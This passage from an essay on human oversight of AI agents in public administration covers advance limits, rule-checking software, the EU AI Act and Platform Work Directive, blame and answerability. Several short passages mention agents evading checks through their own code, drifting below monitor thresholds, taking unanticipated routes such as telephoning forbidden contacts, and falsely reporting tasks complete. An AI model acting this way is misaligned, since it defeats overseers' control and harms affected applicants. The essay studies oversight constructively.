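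They reply that the limits do not have to be complete. The overseer writes down the reasons she can state, marks the points she is undecided on, and finds what is missing through inspection. Many defaults come with her role before she writes anything, such as the duty of confidentiality in a benefits office.

This is a sensible answer for mistakes that people can correct, but a weaker one for irreversible steps, because the first person affected by a gap in the rules is harmed before anyone discovers it. For those steps, the municipality should prohibit everything it has not expressly allowed. If the agent could write only to the applicant from the start, an unforeseen case would result in an unsent letter rather than a revealed address.

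The agent also has to recognise when a consideration applies. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, who found that language models did well on tidy ethical cases but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features of cluttered ones. Benefit files are usually cluttered. The revised table includes the consideration that someone who has left a shared home may not want to be found, but this helps only if the agent notices, among tenancy papers and bank statements, that she has left one.

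People's rules may be no better than their judgement of individual steps. In Yan's experiment, people who had written four rules in advance blocked less overreach than people who judged every action. The experiment covered a single simulated day, so it provides little evidence about whether people write better rules after several rounds of inspection. Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument and do not test this either.

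The proposal also covers only one person supervising one or more agents, and excludes cases where an institution is responsible or several people share oversight. The municipality is an institution, and its managers, lawyers and caseworkers would all have a say in the limits. The cycle could still work there, but someone would have to settle disagreements among them, and the proposal includes no method for doing so.

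### Rules that software applies to the whole run

Once the municipality has written its limits, it still has to enforce them. Kaptein and colleagues propose that software outside the agent check each step before it happens, using rules that take account of the run so far. Each rule $j$ is a function

$$\pi_j(A, P, s^*, \Sigma),$$

where $A$ is the agent's registered identity, $P$ is the record of its steps so far, $s^*$ is the step it wants to take next, and $\Sigma$ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the step would break the rule.

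An ordinary access permission is a simple example of such a rule, because it usually depends only on the agent's identity and the type of step. A written instruction to the model, like Yue's, only makes a forbidden step less likely, so it does not count as one.

The limits in the table need different parts of the formula. The municipality can stop the agent from changing a payment by withholding the permission. To ensure that letters go only to the applicant, the software has to read the recipient's name in the proposed step. The limit on old income entries depends on earlier steps. When the agent proposes a letter at step 9, the software looks up the date of the entry the agent found at step 4, and pauses the run if the entry is too old and the caseworker has not yet approved its use. No permission could enforce this limit, because the agent is allowed both to read the register and to write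 to the applicant. With the shared record, a rule could also count document requests by group across all 400 files.

The software combines the results of all the rules into one score for the step,

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j).$$

Depending on the rules' combined score, the software lets the step pass, pauses the run, or blocks the step and ends the task. During a pause it can ask a person for approval or give the agent a hint. Most practical rules return 0 or 1. If rules return values in between, adding more of them raises the combined score. Three rules that each return 0.1 give about 0.27, but ten give about 0.65, so the software might halt a step that no single rule treats as serious. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations first run new rules in a mode that only records what would have happened.

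Kaptein and colleagues insist that identical inputs must give identical results, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision later. A language model that reviews another agent's steps, like Anthropic's automated check, does not guarantee this, but it may detect something no rule covers. For example, the husband's letter would have passed every rule based on the first version of the limits.

The proposal has other gaps, most of which Kaptein and colleagues point out themselves. Nobody yet has the data to show that a result of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of a violation. An agent that can write and run its own code may get around the checks. Its behaviour can also drift while every step stays below the threshold, so someone still has to inspect the runs. Restrictions may also lead an agent to act in ways no one anticipated. If the municipality prohibits letters to other contacts, for example,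 an agent with access to a telephone service might call them.

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops this kind of software. The best evidence that such rules can work comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose monitor connected requests with earlier steps and sharply reduced the unsafe effects of one agent. They tested it on where data went, which software can track fairly easily. A rule for whether an applicant "failed to cooperate" is much harder to write.

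Software rules can enforce boundaries and triggers more reliably than an instruction can, but they don't replace anticipatory oversight. People still have to choose the purposes, weigh the considerations and notice what the rules don't cover.

### Whether limits set beforehand satisfy Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is "in use". An overseer who writes limits on Monday and reads the logs on Friday may not be watching the system in between. Whether this meets the requirement depends partly on what "in use" means.

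Baum and Laux distinguish the period from a system's first deployment until its retirement from the time when it is actively processing cases for the deployer. Setting limits falls within the longer period but outside the shorter one. If Article 14 refers to the longer period, the municipality oversees its agent throughout the year by writing, checking and revising limits. If it refers to the shorter one, somebody must be able to act while the agent is working.

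Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, and match the technical properties it needs to the abilities listed in paragraph 4:

- The overseer can compare the agent's runs with the limits. This corresponds to point (a), on understanding and monitoring the system.
- She can express the limits as reasons, with exceptions, and not only as a flat list of prohibitions. They think this helps with point (c), on interpreting the output.
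- She can revise individual limits and have the changes take effect promptly. Together with triggers and outside restrictions on the agent, this supports points (d) and (e), on overriding and stopping.

The match is good for point (a), especially for patterns that appear only across many steps, but looser for point (c), because an overseer can state her own reasons clearly and still misread what the agent produced. Baum and colleagues do not match any property to point (b), on automation bias, although an overseer who inspects logs can trust the agent as readily as one who approves its steps.

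Points (d) and (e) are the main difficulty. Point (d) concerns the power to override an output "in any particular situation", but a revised limit affects only later runs. Baum and Laux say that anticipatory control shapes the decision process and cannot change an individual decision. They define a human overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor operations consciously and intervene if necessary, and by their account setting limits counts as human oversight only if the person who sets them also meets this definition. They do not present this as an objection, but it is a good reason to doubt that limits alone are enough.

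Baum and Laux's distinction between anticipatory control and ordinary design offers a reply to part of this objection. They require anticipatory control to take place while the system is in service, apply to a particular deployment, and remain open to revision. A municipality that changes its rule about contacts after a dangerous letter is therefore correcting a system in use, whereas a supplier that fixes a rule in the factory and never revisits it is designing a product. Recital 73 also mentions constraints that the system cannot override, so the legislature clearly regarded some advance limits as part of oversight.

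The most defensible reading of Article 14 is that advance limits count towards effective oversight but are not enough on their own. The municipality also needs triggers that reach a caseworker in time, a working stop function, and someone on duty to use both. Baum and colleagues mostly agree, since they present anticipatory oversight as a complement to reactive oversight. No court or authority has confirmed this reading.

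Researchers disagree about whether triggers that pause the system for human approval count as oversight. Kaptein and colleagues regard such a pause as a direct implementation of Article 14, but add that sending every action to a person would defeat the article's purpose. Baum and Laux classify compulsory approval as human involvement *in* the loop, whereas an overseer stands outside the process. One person may do both, but she then has to judge a process she takes part in. The municipality could have a colleague with no role in approvals inspect the runs, including the caseworker's own decisions.

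Anticipatory oversight would require the provider to build an agent that can accept limits, keep readable records and hand over when a trigger applies. The municipality would write and revise the limits under Article 26. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing the limits could count as a "substantial modification", which would make the municipality a provider under Article 25. This seems unlikely if the provider designed the agent to take such limits and explained how in its instructions, but a municipality would want an answer before it starts.

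### The illusion of control

Anticipatory oversight produces written limits, inspection reports and lists of revisions. Baum and colleagues concede that an organisation can produce all of these documents without changing what its agent does. They cite Faas and colleagues on how a human in the loop can lend legitimacy to decisions that the person did not really control. Written limits could do the same for the municipality, particularly if an inspector checks only whether the documents exist.

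According to Baum and colleagues, their framework makes the illusion of oversight easier to detect but does not prevent it. Passing off a blank form as oversight is harder when people have to state their reasons and refer to actual runs in their inspections. Baum and colleagues also say that the person in charge must answer for harm within her role even if she was not at fault, so a complete file does not excuse her from explaining what happened.

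The tracking condition suggests a more direct check. The municipality can run the same 50 old files under the previous and revised limits and compare the steps the agent proposes. If the revised limits prohibit letters to other contacts and the agent still proposes them, the revision is not working. The municipality can also check how often the limits have changed. If they are the same after a year and 100,000 files, nobody has been reading the runs, unless the first version was remarkably good.

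Inspection takes working time, and an office that bought an agent to save time will be tempted to cut it. Baum and colleagues say that organisations must treat this time as non-negotiable. They also suggest that current systems do not yet meet the technical conditions for anticipatory oversight, citing a study that found eleven kinds of failure in working agents, including reporting tasks as complete when they were not. They would postpone the use of a high-risk agent that cannot meet these conditions rather than lower the conditions. For the municipality, this could mean letting the agent read files and draft letters while caseworkers continue to send the letters and decide on suspensions.

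## Who the overseer is and who answers for failure

If caseworkers keep the decision on suspensions, their oversight depends heavily on what happens to a caseworker who refuses one. Suppose she refuses three of the agent's eight proposals and spends the afternoon phoning the applicants, while a colleague has approved everything by eleven. Her manager, who has a savings target, asks why she is so slow. In the spring the office does not renew her contract, so she loses her job for using the authority she had to change the result in every file.

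The Polish job-centre clerks who rarely changed a profile said this was partly because they feared trouble with their supervisors. Article 26 of the AI Act would help them only a little. It requires deployers to give overseers authority and support but does not stop employers from punishing overseers who use that authority. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but a caseworker who refuses a suspension is not reporting anything. Data protection officers, who check their own organisation's compliance with the GDPR, have stronger protection because the GDPR forbids employers to dismiss or penalise them for doing their work.

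### A law that spells out the overseer's position

The EU has filled this gap for one group of overseers. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, applies to companies that organise work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Uber and Deliveroo are the familiar examples, but Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) points out that the directive can also cover cleaning, care work and translation.

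Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee these systems. It also protects overseers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this work.

| What the overseer must have | Working Party's guidelines on Article 22 GDPR | Article 26, AI Act | Article 10, Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and authority | Yes | Yes | Yes, expressly including authority to override |
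| Training | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Enough colleagues | Not mentioned | Perhaps, as "support" | Yes |
| Protection from dismissal | No | No | Yes |

The directive also stops companies from reducing their duties by adding a human reviewer, as they can under Article 22 GDPR. It covers decisions that an automated system takes *or supports*, so a platform that adds a reviewer still owes the worker an explanation. If the platform blocks an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must also name a contact person to discuss the facts with the worker, and that person needs competence, training and authority too.

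Under Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that would harm the worker as much. A platform cannot avoid this rule by relying on the worker's consent or the needs of the contract, as it might under Article 22. In the recitals, the European Union justifies the rule by the serious impact of such decisions. But the directive does not define what it means for a human to take a decision. If Uber's team in Kraków approved every alert without reading it, a court would have to decide whether the team had taken those decisions.

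The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Article 11(3) also requires the platform to correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". If this means the original decision, the correction can be due before the reply. For example, if a platform blocks a driver on 1 March and he asks for a review on 10 March, the correction is due by 15 March but the reply is not due until 24 March. National legislatures could settle this by stating which decision starts the two-week period for correction.

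The rule that a human must decide is harder to apply to agents. According to the recitals, restricting an account includes limiting a worker's access to assignments. Suppose a dispatch agent offers a driver slightly fewer rides each week because he tends to decline late ones, and after two months his income has halved. That is arguably as bad as a suspension, so a human should have decided it, but the agent never referred a decision to anyone. Platforms must regularly carry out an evaluation with workers' representatives, which could reveal the pattern, but up to two years can pass between evaluations, and the driver could spend much of that time on half his income.

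The directive gives overseers weaker protection than drivers on the burden of proof. If a platform dismisses a driver and he can show facts suggesting that it did so because he used his rights, Article 23 generally makes the platform prove that it had another reason. The directive contains no such rule for overseers, so a reviewer whose contract is not renewed may have to prove her manager's motive.

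Most of this is not yet national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose the directive into their own legislation. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three that had done so (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a count by EUobserver, adds Lithuania and lists Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia as complying in part. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to transpose the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting because they hope the EU will weaken the rules.

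The delay matters because a directive binds states, and people generally cannot rely on one directly against a private company. An overseer at a platform in Germany therefore has no protection under Article 10 yet. No evidence so far shows whether such protection makes overseers more willing to override. The directive will not cover the housing-benefit caseworker, because her municipality is not a platform, but the municipality could add the same protection to its staff rules now.

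### Blame for the nearest person

Protection from a manager does not protect the caseworker from public blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in her position to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. Blaming her protects the system and the people who designed it and chose to use it.

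Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble, and had told staff to test valves in a way that saved money.

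Readers could easily interpret the housing-benefit agent's log the same way. If the applicant loses her home, a journalist who obtains the log will find two dozen entries by software and one approval with a caseworker's name beside it. The log does not record the supplier's decision to treat old register entries as current or the municipality's decision to employ one caseworker for 400 files.

A person in this position may still have done something wrong. Elish opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. American accident investigators later found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Here the idea of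 a moral crumple zone is more useful for questioning the company's role than for defending the driver. Elish draws on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so she shows that moral crumple zones occur, but not how often.

Her other long example, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, is relevant to the hand-over conditions that an agent's owner sets in advance. The autopilot switched itself off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to take over an aircraft whose instruments contradicted each other. An agent that passes on only the files it cannot handle also gives the caseworker her hardest decisions with the least preparation. Her error rate on those files will look high compared with the agent's, even if she is better at the work.

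### Human approval as a legal device

Elish examines how people assign blame after an accident. Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) examines which rules apply in the first place. He uses the term *quasi-automation* for a system that is effectively automatic because the human merely rubber-stamps its results. His cases are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger data, and the removal of posts from social media.

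Wagner argues that the law tends to treat a decision as either the machine's or the person's. Quasi-automation falls in between. Rules on automated decisions do not apply, because a person took part, but rules on human decisions assume a freedom that the person did not have. Wagner proposes examining the person's working conditions, including how much time they have for each case, their qualifications, what information they can see and whether they are actually allowed to depart from the machine's result.

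European law has moved some way towards Wagner's position. The Working Party refused to count token involvement, and neither the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling against Uber nor the SCHUFA judgment treated the formal presence of a human as enough. But Wagner is still right about who bears the risk, because an organisation can treat a reviewer's part as real until a court finds that it was a formality, and few of the people affected will sue.

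### Policies that make a bad tool acceptable

Ben Green's objection is broader, because it would apply even if every overseer were honest, protected and well paid. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by automated systems, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green finds two flaws in them.

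Policies of this kind require people to do something the evidence suggests they do badly. Green cites experiments on over-reliance, including his own, and adds that training and explanations have not reliably solved the problem.

The other flaw follows from this. When everyone wrongly assumes that oversight works, flawed tools become acceptable. Green writes that this also lets vendors and agencies "foist accountability for algorithmic harms onto lower-level human operators". *State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the first effect. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company kept its method secret and nobody outside it could fully check the score. The court required written warnings about the score's limits, and it allowed the score partly because it expected judges to weigh it properly.

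Green proposes replacing human oversight of government algorithms with *institutional oversight*, rather than banning the algorithms. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the tool until they approved it.

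Proof of this kind takes a lot of caseworkers' time. Suppose the municipality plants 20 wrongful suspensions among ordinary proposals and its caseworkers catch 16, or 80%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. If they catch 160 out of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. But planted errors should be rare, because people find more errors when errors are common. If one proposal in ten contains a planted error, a test with 200 planted errors requires 2,000 proposals. At eight proposals a day, one caseworker would need 250 working days. Ten caseworkers working through old files could finish in five weeks. A large city can spare that much staff time, but a small town probably can't.

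The results would also go out of date. A scoring tool stays the same until someone replaces it, but an agent can start behaving differently when its supplier switches to a new language model. The municipality would have to repeat at least part of the test after every such change, and the reviewers would have to decide which changes are large enough to need their approval again.

One fair objection is that Green holds algorithms to a standard that offices without them have never met. No council asked for proof that caseworkers assess files correctly before letting them do it. If caseworkers wrongly suspend 3% of claimants on their own and 2% with an agent, rejecting the agent because its oversight failed the test would keep the worse arrangement in place. The test should therefore compare casework with and without the agent. Green's demand for a justification allows that comparison, and it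 is hard to see how else an agency could show that the tool is appropriate.

### A human, but what for?

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that legislatures often insert a person into an automated process without deciding what that person is there to do. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", which means assuming that combining a human with a machine will combine their strengths. The name comes from an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination has problems of its own, such as the difficulty humans have in taking over suddenly.

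"Humans in the Loop" distinguishes nine roles that a person may have in an automated system. These include correcting errors, keeping things running in an emergency, making a decision more legitimate by giving reasons for it, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, slowing the process down, and taking responsibility if it goes wrong. Sometimes a law keeps a human in the loop mainly to preserve that person's job.

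An overseer's possible roles compete for her time. A caseworker who is there to correct errors should spend her hour checking the income register. If she is there to protect the applicant's dignity, she should spend it on the phone with the applicant, even when the file is clear. If she is there to slow the process down, a target of eight files a day defeats the purpose. An office that mainly wants someone to take responsibility needs only her signature. This is how she becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

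The AI Act is clearer than the GDPR about the purpose of human oversight, which Article 14(2) states is to reduce risks. Article 22 GDPR gives the affected person a right to human intervention but does not state what the intervention should achieve. A municipality subject to both should record what role each of its staff has and give them enough working time to perform it.

### Would a reviewer have stopped Robodebt?

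Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, helps distinguish two kinds of failure. The government wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had understated their income. Its software took each person's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed benefits. The government demanded money back from people in her position unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

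The obvious explanation is that nobody checked. Staff used to investigate about 20,000 such discrepancies a year and could ask an employer for the details. The automated system eventually started about that many investigations a week. A caseworker with an hour for each file would have seen that the woman lost her job halfway through the year.

However, the rule of averaging annual income over fortnights was unlawful. Annual income doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight unless their income was steady. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It later agreed to refund about A$720 million. Staff had also applied averaging by hand, including in the scheme's first year. A reviewer instructed to average would have checked the arithmetic, found it correct and approved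 the debt.

A reviewer at the end would have helped only if they could reject the method as well as the result. Some front-line staff warned that the debts were wrong, but the department carried on. In 2023, the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The lack of a reviewer made the failure faster and larger, but ministers and senior officials had chosen the method.

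Robodebt is good evidence for Green's institutional oversight, because an agency that had to publish its legal basis before starting would have had to confront the 2014 advice. But the Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about the scheme while it was running, and Green's proposal could fail in the same way if the review depends on what the agency chooses to disclose.

The housing-benefit example contains both kinds of error. The outdated job information is a mistake about one applicant, and an attentive caseworker can correct it. If the municipality's rules treat every unanswered letter as a refusal to cooperate, the mistake affects every applicant who doesn't answer a letter, and she will keep seeing it in other files. She needs a way to report it to somebody who can change the rule, and that person should have to reply.

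### Reasons for human involvement other than accuracy

Several of the roles that Crootof and colleagues list for a human overseer do not depend on her catching errors. Much of the criticism of human oversight assumes that she is there to catch them, in which case a software check that catches more should replace her.

One reason is contestability. An applicant who thinks the municipality is wrong needs someone who can listen, understand a fact that fits no field on the form, and change the decision. The Platform Work Directive separates this task from error-checking by requiring a contact person as well as overseers. Another reason is dignity. Many people would object to losing their rent support without any human having considered their situation, even if the software were never wrong. A third is legitimacy, since voters can hold officials to account through a minister or a mayor but cannot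 do the same with software.

These reasons still hold despite the experiments on over-reliance, but they do not justify a token reviewer. A reviewer who approves a suspension without reading the case has not considered the applicant's situation, so she treats the applicant with no more dignity than the software would. She may even do harm, because the applicant will wrongly believe that somebody listened. An office that relies on these reasons should also put its staff where applicants can reach them, which is rarely at the final approval before a suspension.

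In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts the evidence against overseers but reaches a different conclusion than Green. He compares overseers to politicians. Because democracies do not assume that politicians are competent and honest, they limit terms, divide powers, require public reasons and let courts review the results. Laux turns this into six principles for oversight: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, review by courts or other bodies, and transparency. In the benefits office, caseworkers could explain approvals as well as refusals in a sentence, serve as overseers for six months at a time, and decide in pairs when a suspension might lead to an eviction.

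Laux's proposal is easier to adopt than Green's because it improves human oversight without requiring proof beforehand that it works. The lack of required proof is also its main weakness, because two colleagues who share an office and a savings target may just agree with each other, and nobody would find out without testing them. The municipality could combine the two proposals by organising oversight as Laux suggests and measuring it as Green demands.

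The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, took a similar middle position in its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The paper treats the presence of a human as a safeguard only under certain conditions, and concentrates on those conditions. It is guidance and does not bind courts.

### Who answers when the agent chose the step

All these proposals concern people who decide, check or approve, but nobody decided that the agent should infer undeclared wages at step 4. When the applicant asks who is responsible, everyone involved can truthfully say that they did not choose that step.

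They did choose the conditions for it. The provider built an agent that accepts old register entries without checking them, and could have discovered this by testing. The municipality decided to use the agent, set the staffing and authorised it to propose suspensions. The head of the benefits office wrote its goals and limits. The caseworker approved step 22 with a misleading file in front of her. The agent runs on a language model whose developer has never heard of the municipality.

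Gardhouse and colleagues call this fragmented responsibility the "many hands" problem. The AI Act divides duties among providers, deployers and model developers, on the assumption that their roles stay distinct. Agents strain this division because each party knows less about what the others' part will do. Duties to disclose information help but, in Gardhouse and colleagues' view, do not solve the problem. In practice, much of the burden falls on whoever uses the agent. Mitchell and colleagues observe that companies tell users to review and double-check what an agent does, though users have almost no way to do so.

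If the municipality breached the GDPR, the applicant can claim damages from it as the controller, even though many people were involved. In *GP v juris* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that a controller cannot escape liability merely by showing that someone acting under its authority made the mistake. The municipality therefore cannot redirect her claim to the caseworker, regardless of how newspapers report the case.

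Her claim against the provider is weaker. A new EU directive on product liability covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it would not require her to prove that the provider was careless. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for missing rent support. She could claim if the threat of eviction had given her a medically recognised illness and she could show that a defect in the agent was the cause.

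### Answering without being at fault

The applicant wants compensation, but she also wants someone to explain why this happened to her. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets an agent's goals and limits owes her this explanation even if that person did nothing wrong. They call this *strict moral answerability*, an idea they take from co-author Maximilian Kiener's work. As with strict liability in law, "strict" means that it does not depend on intention or negligence.

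The argument has three steps. First, some roles bring a duty to guard against particular kinds of harm, as a driver must guard against collisions and a surgeon against harm during an operation. Second, a person who delegates work to an agent fulfils this duty by writing the agent's limits, inspecting its runs and revising the limits. Third, people must answer for the kinds of harm they had a duty to guard against, so if such harm occurs, the person who delegated the work owes an account of it, whether or not she could have foreseen the particular case.

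An overseer who must account for a harm does not necessarily deserve blame for it. She can *justify* what happened by showing that the limits were right and the agent did nothing wrong. She can *excuse* it by conceding that the limits were wrong and explaining why she could not reasonably have known. She can also reply that the harm lay outside her role, or that the agent did not cause it. If she has none of these replies, she can only acknowledge the harm or apologise, and she may then deserve blame.

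The applicant whose violent husband learned her new address because the agent wrote to him may ask the head of the benefits office why it did. She is still owed an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the language model chose the recipient, because her question is about the limits set for the agent. A justification seems impossible. The head might offer the excuse that the instruction to try other contacts had helped other applicants and that nobody had thought of a case like hers. The excuse is weak, since every benefits office has applicants who have left a violent partner.

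Which party has to answer depends on what went wrong, as the table shows for the benefits office.

| What went wrong | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The limits were reasonable and someone kept checking the runs, but harm occurred anyway | The person who set the limits, without blame |
| The limits were careless, or nobody read the runs | The same person, who may now deserve blame |
| The agent did not follow the limits, or could not take them in | The provider |
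| Several agents or several people in charge were involved | Left open by Baum and colleagues |

Two parties may have to answer for the same harm, in which case each owes a full account. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that assigning more to the provider leaves less for the office. They consider overlapping responsibility an easier problem than a responsibility gap, because it only requires an order in which people answer.

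That order matters a great deal to the applicant, because if the office and the provider each refer her to the other, she is no better off than if neither were answerable. The Platform Work Directive offers a model from a similar situation. Where a platform hires workers through an intermediary, member states must give them the same protection as workers it hires directly, including, if appropriate, by making both companies jointly liable, so that a worker can claim the whole sum from either. The municipality could likewise answer to the applicant first, since she already deals with it, and settle with its supplier afterwards.

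### Objections to strict answerability

The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that no one is answerable for harm they could not have foreseen. On his account, a person must have had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did, and she had no such opportunity if nothing in the situation could have alerted her. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. Someone who had no chance to react at the moment of harm may still have had an earlier chance to take precautions against harm of that type.

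How many failures this reply covers depends on how broadly one describes the type of harm. The head of the benefits office certainly had a chance to take precautions against "disclosing personal data to the wrong person", but she may never have had one against "disclosing an address through a letter that an earlier correction of the rules made possible". Under the broad description she is answerable for almost anything the agent does with data, and under the narrow one for very little. Baum and colleagues use her role to decide which description applies. This works for familiar duties such as confidentiality, but it helps less with harms that no benefits office caused before it had an agent.

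Luck can also affect who has to answer for a failure. Two municipalities might write identical limits with equal care, but only one has an applicant with a violent husband. The head of that office has to face the applicant, while the head of the other never learns that her own rules carry the same danger. Baum and colleagues accept that luck affects what people have to answer for, but deny that bad luck puts anyone at fault, because the head can still offer an excuse. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck of this kind. That seems right for a head of office, who knew what the post involved.

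Requiring an account without blame may also place too light a burden on those responsible. The applicant has to move house again, and an explanation does not pay for the move. Baum and colleagues concede that their proposal makes the separate question of compensation easier to settle but does not settle it. An explanation is still useful if it identifies the rule that failed, because the office can then change that rule before the agent writes to another applicant's husband.

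The most serious worry is that strict answerability could be used as a philosophical defence of the moral crumple zone. An employer could make a caseworker the person in charge of the agent, then point out that she must answer for its actions regardless of fault. Under the proposal, however, the person in charge has a duty to postpone an agent's use if nobody can properly oversee it. Baum and colleagues state this condition for a different purpose, but it prevents this use of strict answerability because a caseworker has no power to postpone anything. She also did not write the limits and cannot hire the colleagues she would need to inspect the runs.

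Strict answerability therefore belongs to whoever can decide whether the municipality uses the agent, and on what terms. In most towns, that is the head of the benefits office or the council. The proposal excludes institutions, so applying it to a council would need an argument that Baum and colleagues have not made. The caseworker answers for whether she opened the register and what she did when she saw the date.
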